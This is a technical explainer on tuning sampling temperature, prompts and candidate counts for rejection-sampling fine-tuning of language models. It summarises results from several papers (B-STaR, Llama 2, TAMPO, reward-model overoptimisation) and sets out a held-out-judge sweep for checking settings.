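With the prompting methods, developers can set one temperature for planning and another for writing the program. Raising the planning temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased the number of solved problems from 146 to 169 for GROOT and from 143 to 162 for Verbalized Sampling, averaged over writing temperatures. Raising the writing temperature helped only up to 1.0, and at 2.0 the two methods each solved 141. This is probably because the model can still carry out an unusual plan carefully, while one random token can break a program.

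Gurung and colleagues then trained the model on the correct answers from each method. The table shows results on hard problems from two other benchmarks, LiveCodeBench and OJBench, averaged over three training runs. Hard problems are again those the original model solved at most twice in 64 attempts.

| Candidates per training problem | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 5.2% |
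| 4 ordinary, T = 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| 4 ordinary, T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 8.0% |
| 64 ordinary, T = 0.85 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 6.5% |
| 64 ordinary, T = 1.5 | 0.3% | 2.1% | 7.9% |
| 4 from GROOT | 1.4% | 6.7% | 15.5% |
| 4 from Verbalized Sampling | 1.8% | 7.6% | 17.5% |

Raising the temperature to 1.5 helped slightly more than drawing 16 times as many candidates at T = 0.85, and it added almost no compute. At T = 1.5, increasing the number of candidates from 4 to 64 did not help further. Both prompting methods achieved about three times the pass@8 of the best ordinary sampling configuration.

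Neither the number of correct answers nor the extra compute for the planning step explains the difference. Verbalized Sampling supplied 194 training examples, while 64 ordinary candidates at T = 1.5 supplied 1,080. The planning step adds about 25% to the compute needed for four candidates, but a model trained on eight ordinary candidates at T = 1.5 reached only 2.5% at pass@8.

The gains come mostly from problems of moderate difficulty. On LiveCodeBench's easy problems, the original model already had a pass@64 of 97.7%, which left little room for improvement. On OJBench's hard problems, training on GROOT answers raised pass@64 only from 2.0% to 2.4%.

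Single-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the full LiveCodeBench fell slightly, from 34.3% to 32.4% with GROOT and 32.8% with Verbalized Sampling. Much of this loss comes from longer answers. On the Cobalt training problems, the share of answers that hit the limit of about 8,000 tokens rose from 3% to 28% with GROOT and 33% with Verbalized Sampling. When Gurung and colleagues doubled the limit, pass@1 on LiveCodeBench was 34.2% and 35.0%, respectively, compared with 34.1% for the model trained on four ordinary candidates.

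The longer answers suggest that the trained models may do better on hard problems partly because they reason for longer, regardless of how varied the training data is. None of these comparisons holds answer length fixed.

The experiments cover only models with about four billion parameters. With Nemotron3-Nano-4B, the prompting methods again led after fine-tuning, at 19.9% and 20.8% pass@64 on hard problems, compared with 14.9% for the best model trained on ordinary candidates. That lead disappeared after further reinforcement learning, when the model that started from Verbalized Sampling reached 33.6%, the one from four ordinary candidates 33.3%, and the one from GROOT 31.0%. With Qwen, most of the lead remained after reinforcement learning.

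Combining temperature and prompting can also help when there is no pass-or-fail check. In a second task, the model planned about the next 200 words of a novel. Gurung and colleagues scored each plan by how much it reduced the original model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, on the real passage. They trained on high-scoring plans and counted the test passages for which at least one of 16 new plans reduced perplexity by 10% or more.

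| Sampling method | Plans sampled at T = 0.85 | Plans sampled at T = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 10.1% |
| GROOT | 12.4% | 14.0% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 13.7% | 15.1% |

The higher temperature helped in every row, but changing the prompt helped more.

### Training on incorrect answers

Gurung and colleagues also trained models only on programs that failed the tests, to separate the effect of variety from that of correctness. On the hard held-out problems, these models scored 5.0% pass@8 with GROOT and 5.4% with Verbalized Sampling. Training on correct programs from the same methods gave 6.7% and 7.6%, and training on 1,080 correct ordinary programs gave 2.1%.

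Failed programs could help, since a program can follow a sensible plan and still fail because of one wrong index or a slow loop. The model may learn from such programs to try a wider range of plans, and may avoid the mistake in some of its later attempts.

The training sets had very different sizes, which weakens the comparison. Four GROOT candidates for each of 1,833 problems gave 220 correct programs and up to about 7,100 incorrect ones. The advantage was much smaller in the novel-planning task, where Gurung and colleagues matched the sizes. With eight attempts, models trained on the worst GROOT plans reached the 10% threshold on 7.5% of passages, compared with 10.6% for the best GROOT plans and 6.8% for the best ordinary plans.

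Training on incorrect answers also lowered the success rate of single attempts. On the full versions of LiveCodeBench and OJBench, average pass@1 fell from 21.8% for the original model to 19.9% and 19.7%. A developer who needs one good answer per prompt would be worse off with this data.

In other work, fine-tuning without the filter made the model much worse. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) describes fine-tuning GLM-4.6 on 1,181 of its own runs on long agent tasks. The model's average benchmark score was 0.421 with rejection sampling but 0.205 with the same number of unfiltered runs, which is well below its score before fine-tuning. An agent run contains many steps, so an early mistake can make everything after it a bad example.

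OpenThoughts found that no filter clearly beat training on everything, but its answers came from a strong teacher. The safest reading of these results is that developers should keep the correctness filter and work more on varying the approaches. For very hard prompts with almost no correct answers, a small trial of training on failed but sensible attempts may be worthwhile if the developer measures single-attempt accuracy as well as pass@N.

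### How well the source suits the model

In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled text from pretrained models without prompts or a scorer, at temperatures of 0.75, 1.0 and 1.25. They then trained a model on about five million tokens of this text for 40 passes. Because the method has no selection step, it gives only indirect evidence about rejection-sampling fine-tuning.

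Training Qwen2.5-0.5B on text sampled at T = 1.25 quickly raised its accuracy on grade-school mathematics, but the gain faded as training continued. The two lower temperatures gave smaller, steadier gains, though these also faded when the prompt included worked examples. On programming problems, the three temperatures gave similar small improvements. LLaMA-3.2-1B did not improve at mathematics at any temperature.

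The gains at T = 1.0 are a little surprising, since training a model on its own unselected samples from T = 1.0 should leave it unchanged on average. The gains probably come from repeated passes over one limited sample, which would make them hard to predict for another model or dataset.

The source of the training text mattered more than the temperature. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved most when it trained on its own text. Text from Qwen2.5-7B came next, followed by text from Qwen3-8B, a more capable model with a different training recipe. Text from LLaMA-3.2-1B helped least and often did harm. When LLaMA was the student, Qwen text did not beat LLaMA's own text at any of the three temperatures on the benchmarks where LLaMA improved at all.

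Average likelihood did not predict which text would help. At T = 1.25, text from Qwen2.5-0.5B and text from LLaMA were almost equally unlikely under the Qwen model, with average losses of 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only the Qwen text improved the model's reasoning. Alemohammad and colleagues suggest that the updates must build on abilities the student already has, but this is still a hypothesis because they did not measure the updates directly.

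Developers need not avoid other model families. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, answers from gpt-oss-120b greatly improved a Qwen student, although the two models have different architectures and vocabularies. Those answers were worked solutions to hard problems, and such solutions contain far more useful information than text written without a prompt.

A stronger teacher can also help in one setting and hurt in another. Gurung and colleagues generated training answers with a 235-billion-parameter Qwen teacher instead of the four-billion-parameter Qwen model, and made the same change for Nemotron with a 120-billion-parameter teacher. The table shows pass@64 on the hard held-out problems after fine-tuning. The Qwen rows use the longer token limit.

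| Student | Sampling method | Own answers | Teacher's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Ordinary | 5.8% | 13.4% |
| | GROOT | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| | Verbalized Sampling | 22.8% | 17.7% |
| Nemotron3-Nano-4B | Ordinary | 8.8% | 13.8% |
| | GROOT | 19.9% | 25.7% |
| | Verbalized Sampling | 20.8% | 27.4% |

Gurung and colleagues think the Nemotron models may reason more alike than the Qwen models. With both families, the student did better when trained on its own answers from either prompting method than when trained on a teacher's ordinary answers.

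### Choosing between temperature, prompts and several models

Raising the temperature is the easiest change, so it makes sense to try it first when most candidates are near-duplicates and the scorer reliably removes bad ones. The number of prompts with at least one accepted answer shows roughly when to stop. In the Cobalt experiment, this number rose up to T = 1.5 and fell sharply by T = 2.5. However, it only roughly predicts how well the trained model will perform. On the same problems, 64 candidates at T = 1.5 solved about six times as many prompts as 4 candidates did, but the two trained models performed almost equally well.

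A low temperature suits steps where one accurate result is enough. *Robo-Instruct* (Hu, Guha and colleagues, 2024) generated training data for models that write robot programs. It sampled the programs at T = 1.0, ran each one in a simulator that caught impossible actions, and resampled up to three times after a failure. Because a program could pass the simulator without following its instruction, a language model then rewrote the instruction to match the program. T = 0.3 gave the best results for this rewriting step.

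The rewriting step raised a fine-tuned CodeLlama model's accuracy from 63.75% to 68.75% under greedy decoding. A good rewrite has to describe one fixed program, so extra variety mostly adds errors, and the simulator can't catch a misleading instruction. Undetected errors favor a lower temperature here, as they do with a noisy reward model.

Changing the prompt is the better choice when a higher temperature produces new wording but no new approaches. To check for this, developers can take the accepted answers to a few dozen hard prompts at two temperatures and group them by approach, either by reading them or by using a judge. If the groups are the same at both temperatures, asking the model for a list of approaches will probably add more variety than raising T again, though it requires a planning call and may make the trained model's answers longer.

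Pooling candidates from several models helps when the models fail on different prompts. In an invented example, model A solves half the prompts 10% of the time and the other half 0.1% of the time, and model B has the opposite strengths. Drawing 32 candidates per prompt from A alone would solve about 50% of the prompts. Drawing 16 from each model would solve about 82%. If both models were strong on the same half, splitting the draws would not change the number of prompts solved.

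Yuan and colleagues got better trained models by pooling answers from four LLaMA models, but their pool was also four times as large. Combining sources does not always help. When Gurung and colleagues combined GROOT and Verbalized Sampling answers from one model, the trained model did no better than with Verbalized Sampling alone. Before paying for a full pool, a developer can run a small pilot to see whether two models solve different prompts.

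Developers need to tune the temperature separately for each model in the pool. If a reward model or judge scores the answers, they should also count how many selected answers come from each model. A scorer that gives higher scores to one model's style could fill the selected set with that model's answers, and samples from the other models would add little to training.

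## Changing temperature from one training round to the next

After a round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, a model's answers at the same temperature often become more similar to one another, so a temperature that worked in the first round may produce too little variety in the third. Raising the temperature can restore some of that variety, and a few methods choose the new value automatically.

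### Why answers become more alike

The temperature causes part of the narrowing. Training a model on its own samples from temperature T in effect divides its logits by T, and sampling in the next round divides them by T again. Relative to the original model, the second round therefore samples at an effective temperature of T² and the third at T³.

The table shows the effect of using T = 0.7 in every round on the three tokens with original logits of 2, 1 and 0. The values hold if the model fits its samples perfectly and developers discard none of them.

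| Round | Temperature relative to the original model | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 77.1% | 18.5% | 4.4% |
| 2 | 0.49 | 87.2% | 11.3% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 0.34 | 94.6% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

If C is an error, losing it is an improvement. But B may begin a different valid solution, and its probability falls by almost three-quarters.

In this idealized case, the temperature needs to be corrected only once. Raising T from 0.7 to 1.0 in the second round gives the same distribution as in the first, and keeping it at 1.0 in later rounds preserves that distribution. In real training, the model fits the samples only partly, so the drift is slower.

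Selection narrows the answers further, so each round gains less even if N stays the same. Suppose scores are normal and developers keep the best of 10 candidates. The selected answers score 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average, but the standard deviation of their scores is only 0.59 times the original. If the next model reproduced these answers, picking the best of 10 again would raise the average by roughly 0.90 of the original standard deviation, and a third round would add about 0.53.

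With a pass-or-fail check, rare solutions can drop out of the training data by chance even if developers keep every correct candidate. A solution that the model writes 2% of the time has a 52% chance of not appearing among 32 samples, in which case the next model trains only on the alternatives.

In *B-STAR*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured the narrowing in Mistral 7B over nine rounds on MATH competition problems, with 32 candidates per problem at T = 1.0. When they selected answers by the final result alone, the share of distinct equations among the correct answers fell steeply. The share of problems for which the model found several different correct answers rose at first and then declined. Since T was 1.0, the repeated division of logits can't explain this, so the remaining explanations are selection and repeated training on similar answers.

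A separate comparison in the same paper shows a possible downside of this. After self-training with an answer check, the model solved 23.0% of the MATH test problems in one attempt, compared with 17.0% for a model fine-tuned only on the original solutions. But its pass@32 was lower, at 57.2% compared with 60.8%, which means it could solve fewer problems within 32 attempts even though it was more reliable on the ones it could solve.

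However, narrowing does not always reduce coverage. Zeng and colleagues sampled from Llama-3-8B on the APPS programming problems at T = 0.4, a temperature low enough that repeated sharpening should be severe, and pass@32 still rose from 43.5% to 45.8%. A model can learn to solve new problems faster than it loses alternative solutions, so developers need to measure variety after each round instead of assuming it has fallen.

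### Llama 2's reward curves

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the need to change the temperature between rounds. Meta's developers used human feedback to train five successive versions of a chat model, named RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. New human comparisons arrived between versions, so the reward model and the set of prompts changed along with the chat model.

Up to RLHF-V4, training used only rejection sampling. Later training also applied proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm, to the rejection-sampled model before sampling again. Only the 70-billion-parameter model generated candidates, K for each prompt. The best reward model available at the time scored them, and both the large model and the smaller ones were trained on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. The description of the procedure gives no value for K.

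Touvron and colleagues plotted the maximum and median reward among N samples, with N from 1 to 100, averaged over their training prompts. The maximum rose with N while the median stayed flat. They interpreted the gap between the two as the potential gain from training on the best answer.

Under the normal model, the median equals the mean m(T), so this gap is s(T)·c_N. The gap is the gain in reward-model points, and the gain in true quality is smaller.

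They then plotted the maximum reward at different temperatures for two models, one before human-feedback training and one after it. The best temperature differed between the two. For the model trained with human feedback, it was between 1.2 and 1.3 when drawing 10 to 100 samples. They give no range for the earlier model, so the size of the shift is unclear. They conclude that developers with a limited computing budget need to readjust the temperature as training progresses.

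The best temperature probably rises in later versions of the model because the distribution of answers changes. Touvron and colleagues report that the worst answers gradually disappeared over successive versions. Once a model rarely writes very bad answers, raising the temperature probably lowers average quality less. Touvron and colleagues rule out longer training as the explanation, since every version started from the base model and trained for the same number of steps.

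A temperature of 1.2 to 1.3 is still a poor default for other models. It maximizes scores from the same kind of reward model that selects the training data, and the curves include no human judgments, so the best temperature for actual quality may be lower.

The reward model is also more accurate when the candidates differ more in quality. On Meta's own helpfulness test set, the helpfulness reward model agreed with people 80.7% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time, close to chance, when they had called the difference negligible or were unsure. A sharpened model produces more similar candidates, so there is less quality to gain from choosing well, and the reward model is more likely to choose badly.

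### Different effects on factual and creative prompts

Human-feedback training reduced the variety of Llama 2's answers more for some prompts than for others. Touvron and colleagues took 10 creative prompts, such as requests for a poem, and 10 factual ones, such as questions about capital cities. They drew 25 responses to each prompt at each of 15 temperatures from 0.1 to 1.5 and measured the overlap in wording with Self-BLEU, which is lower when responses differ more.

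After human-feedback training, raising the temperature added variety on creative prompts much as it had before. On factual prompts, it had less effect with each version, and the model kept giving the same response even at high temperatures.

No single temperature can therefore restore the earlier variety on every prompt. If developers raise T until the average variety across all prompts returns to its old level, responses to creative prompts may become too random while responses to factual ones barely change. Measuring variety separately for each type of prompt avoids this. The experiment used only ten prompts per type, so it gives little idea of how large the difference would be on other prompts.

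### Lost rhymes and samples from earlier rounds

Up to and including RLHF-V3, the developers trained each version only on samples from the version immediately before it. The models improved overall, but when the developers read RLHF-V3's output, they noticed that it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming lines in poems.

In later rounds, Touvron and colleagues added the top-scoring samples from all earlier versions to the training data. They say this considerably improved performance and dealt with the lost abilities, but give no figures. They regard the problem as forgetting, in which a model loses an ability that its newer training data no longer exercises.

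A higher temperature might not have restored the rhymes. A model that has almost stopped writing good rhymes will still produce few of them, and the reward model may not give the highest scores to those few. Samples from earlier rounds still contain the rhymes and require no new generation, but a developer should score them again with the current reward model, since scores from two reward models may not be comparable.

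Old samples come from weaker models, so they could hold back the new model if they took up much of the training set. Keeping only the top-scoring old answers reduces this risk.

### B-STaR

In the 2024 paper, Zeng and colleagues also propose B-STaR, an algorithm that starts every round by choosing a new temperature and a threshold that an answer's score must exceed to enter the training data. It tries different combinations of the two on 600 training problems, uses the best one to generate and select answers for all 11,500 problems, and trains for 500 steps. The next round continues from the resulting model.

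The best combination is the one with the highest average balance score. For one problem, let n be the number of selected answers, n′ the number of different correct answers among them, and n* a target. The balance score is then

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*},1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n}.$$

The first factor is higher when sampling finds enough correct answers, and the second is higher when few of the selected answers are wrong. The target, n*, depends on the amount of training data per round. Zeng and colleagues wanted 67,500 answers from 11,500 problems, or 5.9 per problem, so they rounded n* up to 6.

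Here is an invented problem sampled at three temperatures, with no duplicates among the selected answers:

| T | Selected answers | Correct answers | Balance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 4 | 4/6 × 4/4 = 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8 | 1 × 8/10 = 0.80 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 8 | 1 × 8/20 = 0.40 |

At T = 0.5, all the selected answers are correct, but there are too few of them. At T = 1.2, there are as many correct answers as at T = 0.9, along with 12 wrong ones. B-STaR would choose T = 0.9 if the other problems gave similar results. The cap at 1 keeps easy problems from dominating the average, since a problem with 30 correct answers counts no more than a problem with 6.

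If selection uses only an answer check, every selected answer is correct, so the second factor is always 1. The balance score then measures how close each problem comes to having six different correct answers. This is stricter than pass@N, which requires only one correct answer.

In the mathematics experiments, the score combined a point for a correct final answer with a rating from a process reward model, which evaluates each step of a solution. The algorithm chose a threshold of −0.1 in every round after the first, which is harder to interpret than its choice of temperature. As the paper defines the combined score, practically every correct answer already passes at a threshold of 0, so lowering it to −0.1 should mostly admit more wrong answers and reduce the balance score. The formula in the paper may not match the software exactly.

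### How the temperature changed over nine rounds

Zeng and colleagues searched temperatures from 0.5 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1, then repeated the experiment with steps of 0.05. These are the temperatures that the algorithm chose for Mistral 7B:

| Round | T, steps of 0.1 | Balance score, steps of 0.1 | T, steps of 0.05 | Balance score, steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.470 | 0.65 | 0.500 |
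| 2 | 0.8 | 0.538 | 0.75 | 0.557 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.589 | 1.05 | 0.591 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.621 | 0.95 | 0.626 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.646 | 1.05 | 0.652 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 0.660 | 0.85 | 0.665 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 0.673 | 1.05 | 0.679 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0.678 | 1.15 | 0.682 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.679 | 1.05 | 0.684 |

They attribute the rise in temperature to a change in what limits the model. At first it makes many mistakes, so a low temperature helps it produce enough correct answers. Later it answers more accurately but repeats itself, so it needs a higher temperature to find different solutions.

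Most of the rise happened in the first three or four rounds. After that, the temperature fluctuated around 1.0 without a clear trend. The idealized calculation also predicts a plateau near 1, because sampling at T = 1 adds no sharpening of its own, but the match may be a coincidence.

The dips to 0.9 and 0.85 probably mean little. If the balance scores of individual problems had a standard deviation of 0.4, an average over 600 problems would have a standard error of 0.016. Using the same 600 problems at each temperature makes the comparison more precise, but the scores at neighboring temperatures may still be too close to tell apart. Developers could avoid reacting to noise by changing T only when another value is clearly better.

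Searching eight temperatures on 600 problems would take 307,200 candidates if each problem got 64 candidates per temperature, the same number as in the main run. That is 42% of the 736,000 needed for a full round, although Zeng and colleagues call the extra computation negligible. Trying different thresholds requires no new candidates. To shrink the search, a developer could draw fewer candidates per problem or test only the current temperature and its two neighbors, which would reduce it to 16% of a round.

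### How much the adjustments helped

Zeng and colleagues compared B-STaR with an otherwise similar method that kept the temperature at 1.0 and the threshold at 0. The table gives single-attempt accuracy for Mistral 7B.

| Settings | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Both fixed | 46.8% | 23.2% |
| Only the threshold adjusted | 49.1% | 24.6% |
| Only the temperature adjusted | 53.1% | 25.0% |
| Both adjusted | 53.8% | 27.8% |
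| Fixed at T = 1.1, threshold −0.1 | 40.4% | 18.2% |

Adjusting the temperature alone accounts for nearly all of the gain on GSM8K but less than half of the gain on MATH. An appendix gives the full method's GSM8K score as 53.1% instead of 53.8%. If the appendix figure is correct, the threshold added nothing on GSM8K.

The last row uses, from the start, the settings that B-STaR reached by its final round. They did worse than the ordinary fixed settings on both tests, so a temperature that suits the end of training can be harmful at the beginning. Zeng and colleagues also tried every combination of four temperatures and five thresholds, keeping each combination fixed for the whole run, and none did as well as B-STaR.

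The benefit may come mainly from the cooler start. From the fourth round on, B-STaR's temperatures were within 0.1 of the fixed value of 1.0, so the two methods differed most in the first three rounds. Yan and colleagues' schedule also starts cooler, moving from T = 0.6 to T = 1.0 within a single training run. Using a low temperature for two rounds and then fixing it at 1.0 would test whether the search is necessary.

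The large drop in the last row also raises doubts about the precision of these results. Raising T by 0.1 and lowering the threshold by 0.1 reduced GSM8K accuracy by 6.4 points, about as much as B-STaR gained. Either training is extremely sensitive to these settings, or results vary a lot from run to run. The paper reports no range across repeated runs.

The programming experiment isolates the effect of temperature better, because unit tests replace the reward model and there is no threshold to adjust. B-STaR reached 19.6% on APPS, compared with 17.3% for the fixed-temperature version. However, the fixed temperature was 0.4, the lowest value in B-STaR's search range, and a better fixed value might have narrowed the gap.

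With a stronger model, Llama-3.1-8B, B-STaR beat the fixed settings by smaller margins on mathematics. It scored 61.6% against 59.7% on GSM8K and 29.2% against 27.8% on MATH. Stronger models also gained less in the experiments on dividing draws among prompts.

B-STaR needs gold labels because n′ counts correct answers. A developer could instead count the answers a reward model accepts, but the search would then favor temperatures that produce many different accepted answers, including wrong ones.

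### Rules that need no gold labels

Developers can use reward curves like Llama 2's to choose a temperature without an answer key. After each round, they can draw new curves from a few hundred prompts and choose the temperature with the highest expected best score at the planned N. If the scorer is inaccurate, the choice can gradually shift toward temperatures that produce text it scores too highly.

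A temperature rule based on how similar the answers are doesn't need the scorer. *Generalists vs. Specialists* (Chen, Stanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such a rule in LLOME, a method that trains a language model to improve token sequences in artificial problems modeled on protein design. In each round, the model edits the best sequences found so far, and an exact scoring function evaluates 2,000 of the edited sequences.

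By default, LLOME samples greedily and at six temperatures from 0.6 to 1.6. After each round, it computes the average Hamming distance (the share of positions at which two sequences differ) of the model's outputs. If the average is below 0.075, the next round adds 0.6 to all six temperatures, and if it is between 0.075 and 0.1, the next round adds 0.4. A third band adds 0.2, but its limits are unclear because of a misprint. Each increase is added to the default temperatures rather than to the previous round's, so the temperature never exceeds 2.2.

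The thresholds correspond to very similar sequences. In a 32-token sequence, a distance of 0.075 means only two or three positions differ. The paper does not say whether it measures the distance between the outputs or between each output and the sequence the model was editing, so developers can't copy the thresholds directly, even for a similar task.

Raising the temperature did not always prevent collapse. In some experiments, a version of LLOME that trained on pairs of better and worse sequences had to stop early because it no longer produced enough unique sequences for the next round. Edits that changed more than 30% of a sequence were also a problem, because the result satisfied the problem's constraints less than 20% of the time. The main experiments compare training objectives, so they do not show how much the temperature rule contributed.

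Hamming distance works poorly for ordinary text, because one inserted word shifts everything after it. A developer could apply the same idea by counting distinct answers per prompt, using equation lists, syntax trees or a judge to group them. If eight draws averaged 4.0 distinct answers in the first round and 3.3 in the second, the developer could raise T until the average returned to 4.0. In the earlier five-answer example, drawing 13 candidates instead of 8 at the lower temperature had the same effect, so a larger N is an alternative when a higher T causes too many errors.

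A rule that sets temperature by variety alone needs an upper limit, because gibberish is also varied. Warning signs that the temperature is too high include answers that break off, switch languages or reach the length limit, all of which can be detected without labels. If a scorer is available, a falling median score is another warning sign.

### Choosing a temperature by entropy

*Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) uses entropy, a measure of how spread out a probability distribution is, to choose a temperature when a model answers each question several times. *Temperature as a Meta-Policy* (Dang, Lan and colleagues, 2026) notes that this method is for inference and doesn't address how the temperature should change during training.

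The simplest way to use entropy between rounds is to raise T until the average entropy per token returns to its earlier value. This works well if training has only divided all the logits by a constant. For instance, if a model has fitted samples drawn at T = 0.7, sampling from it at T = 1/0.7, or about 1.43, restores the original distribution exactly.

Useful training also lowers the probability of errors in particular. In the three-token example, the original probabilities of A, B and C at T = 1 are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%, with an entropy of 0.83. Suppose training changes them to 70%, 29% and 1%, where B is a valid alternative and C is an error. The entropy falls to 0.65, although no useful variety has disappeared. Restoring it to 0.83 requires a temperature of about 1.75, which raises the probability of the error from 1% to about 5%.

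A drop in entropy is therefore a reason to look at the answers, but it doesn't prove that the temperature is too low. Counting distinct accepted answers is more informative because it excludes variety that the scorer rejects. It takes more work, though, because the answers have to be grouped, while entropy can be computed directly from the token probabilities.

### How the recipes compare

The table lists temperature and candidate count for the multi-round methods, including ReST-EM, the early method that Singh and colleagues tested. It excludes reinforcement learning, which updates the model after every small batch instead of after a large round of sampling.

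| Method | Temperature | Candidates per prompt | What changes T | Gold labels needed to set T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM | 0.7 | 32 or 64 | Nothing | No |
| Llama 2 | Best at 1.2 to 1.3 after human-feedback training | No value given | Reward curves for the current model | No |
| B-STaR, mathematics | 0.5, rising to 1.1 | 64 | Highest balance score | Yes |
| B-STaR, programming | Between 0.4 and 1.1 | 32 for the fixed-temperature methods | Highest balance score | Yes |
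| LLOME | 0.6 to 1.6, plus up to 0.6 | 10 per temperature at each editing step | Similarity of the last outputs | No |

None of these methods changes the candidate count between rounds. Zeng and colleagues found in early trials that drawing more candidates generally improved the balance score, so they used as many as their computing budget allowed and adjusted only the other settings.

### Temperature during reinforcement learning

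TAMPO, a newer method from Dang and colleagues, learns the temperature during reinforcement learning. It trains the model with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. TAMPO uses the same answers to choose the next temperature to try, so it needs no extra sampling.

TAMPO calculates how probable each answer would have been at 10 temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5, which only requires dividing the logits by a different number. It then adds credit to the temperatures that make an answer most probable if the answer's reward was above average, and subtracts credit from them if the reward was below average. TAMPO keeps a running average of these credits and turns it into probabilities for choosing the next temperature.

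Dang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 200 steps with eight answers per question. The table shows average results on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Training temperature | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.9 | 42.0% | 60.8% |
| Fixed at 1.2 | 41.6% | 61.1% |
| Fixed at 1.5 | 42.6% | 62.1% |
| Rising steadily from 0.9 to 1.5 | 42.8% | 59.7% |
| Chosen by TAMPO | 44.5% | 63.8% |

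TAMPO did best on both measures, but its advantage depends on its settings. When it always used the temperature with the most credit instead of sampling among good ones, pass@1 fell to 40.9%, below every fixed temperature in the table. With a slower running average, pass@1 was 41.6%. Changing these settings affected pass@1 more than changing the fixed temperature did, so a developer who adopts TAMPO might have two settings to tune instead of one.

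TAMPO's temperature also moved in the opposite direction from B-STaR's. After a short warm-up at 1.0, TAMPO favored values around 1.3 and then gradually lowered them. TAMPO started with a model that already solved 76.2% of its MATH test problems, while B-STaR started with one that had just learned the task.

B-STaR counts distinct correct answers, so it favors a higher temperature when a model starts repeating itself. TAMPO instead favors the temperatures at which successful answers are most probable, and these tend to fall as the model becomes more confident in good answers. TAMPO still needs a trusted scorer because its rewards come from checking answers.

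TAMPO's calculation could reduce the compute needed for B-STaR's search by estimating results at nearby temperatures from existing candidates. A developer would weight each candidate by how much more or less probable it is at the new temperature. The weights become very uneven for long answers. If a temperature change makes every token 1% more probable, a 1,000-token answer becomes about 21,000 times as probable, and a handful of candidates can determine the whole estimate. The method is therefore most promising for short answers and small changes in temperature.

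## Checking settings with held-out judges and judge ensembles

Without gold labels, a developer can check a temperature or candidate count with a held-out judge, a second scorer that was not used to choose the training data. The scorer that chose the data can't be used for this check because its scores rise whether or not the answers improve.

Adding a candidate to a pool cannot lower the highest score given by the selecting scorer, A, so the average winning score grows with the number of candidates, N. Even if A's scores were pure normally distributed noise, the top-scoring candidate of 64 would score on average 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but it would be no better than one chosen at random. A's winning scores are just as unreliable for comparing temperatures, because they also rise if a higher temperature makes A's mistakes larger.

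### What happens to quality as N grows

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the gap between a reward model's scores and actual quality. Human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labeled pairs of answers with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then picked the best of N answers with a small model and scored that answer with the large one.

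As N grew, the large model's score first rose and then fell, while the small model's score kept rising. The large model's score, measured from its starting value, followed the formula

$$R=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\ln N-\frac{N-1}{N}} .$$

Here d measures how far selection moves the answers away from the model's ordinary output, and α and β depend on the small reward model. d grows slowly, from 0.80 at N = 4 to 1.78 at N = 64 and 2.43 at N = 1,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to N = 1,000 and confirmed it in a new experiment with N up to 60,000.

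The score peaks at d = α/(2β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is near N = 150. The gain is 0.90 at N = 16, 0.99 at N = 64, 1.00 at the peak and 0.95 at N = 1,000. In an example like this, overshooting the peak mostly wastes compute, and quality drops seriously only at very large N.

Normally distributed scorer noise can't explain the fall, because in the earlier calculation the winner's quality always rises with N under such noise. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well after the extra length stops helping.

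The amount of preference data also limits how much selection can achieve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter reference model and small Qwen3 reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They tested each reward model on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest quality gain at any N grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. √(ln M) rises only from 2.5 to 3.6 over this 500-fold range of M. The exact curve is uncertain because ln M fitted almost equally well for the smallest reward model, but growth is slow under both fits.

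Their theory also gives an upper limit on the gain:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}} .$$

K is the allowed distance from the original model (it corresponds to d² above), σ is the spread in answer quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the second term, drawing more candidates no longer raises the limit. Developers can't calculate N from this formula because p is a theoretical quantity and there is no obvious way to measure it. But the formula suggests that extra candidates will stop helping sooner when the reward model was trained on little data.

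Both experiments used a reward model in place of human judges. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may make similar mistakes, in which case real quality could start falling earlier than their curves suggest.

### A sweep with two scorers

A developer can run a smaller version of these experiments before choosing T and N. This requires the scorer A that selects the candidates and a held-out judge B.

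1. Set aside 300 prompts that resemble the training prompts but will not enter training.
2. Draw 64 candidates per prompt at each of three temperatures, such as 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. This gives 57,600 candidates.
3. Score them all with A and sort each prompt's candidates at each temperature by that score.
4. Score the same candidates with B, without showing B the temperature or A's score.
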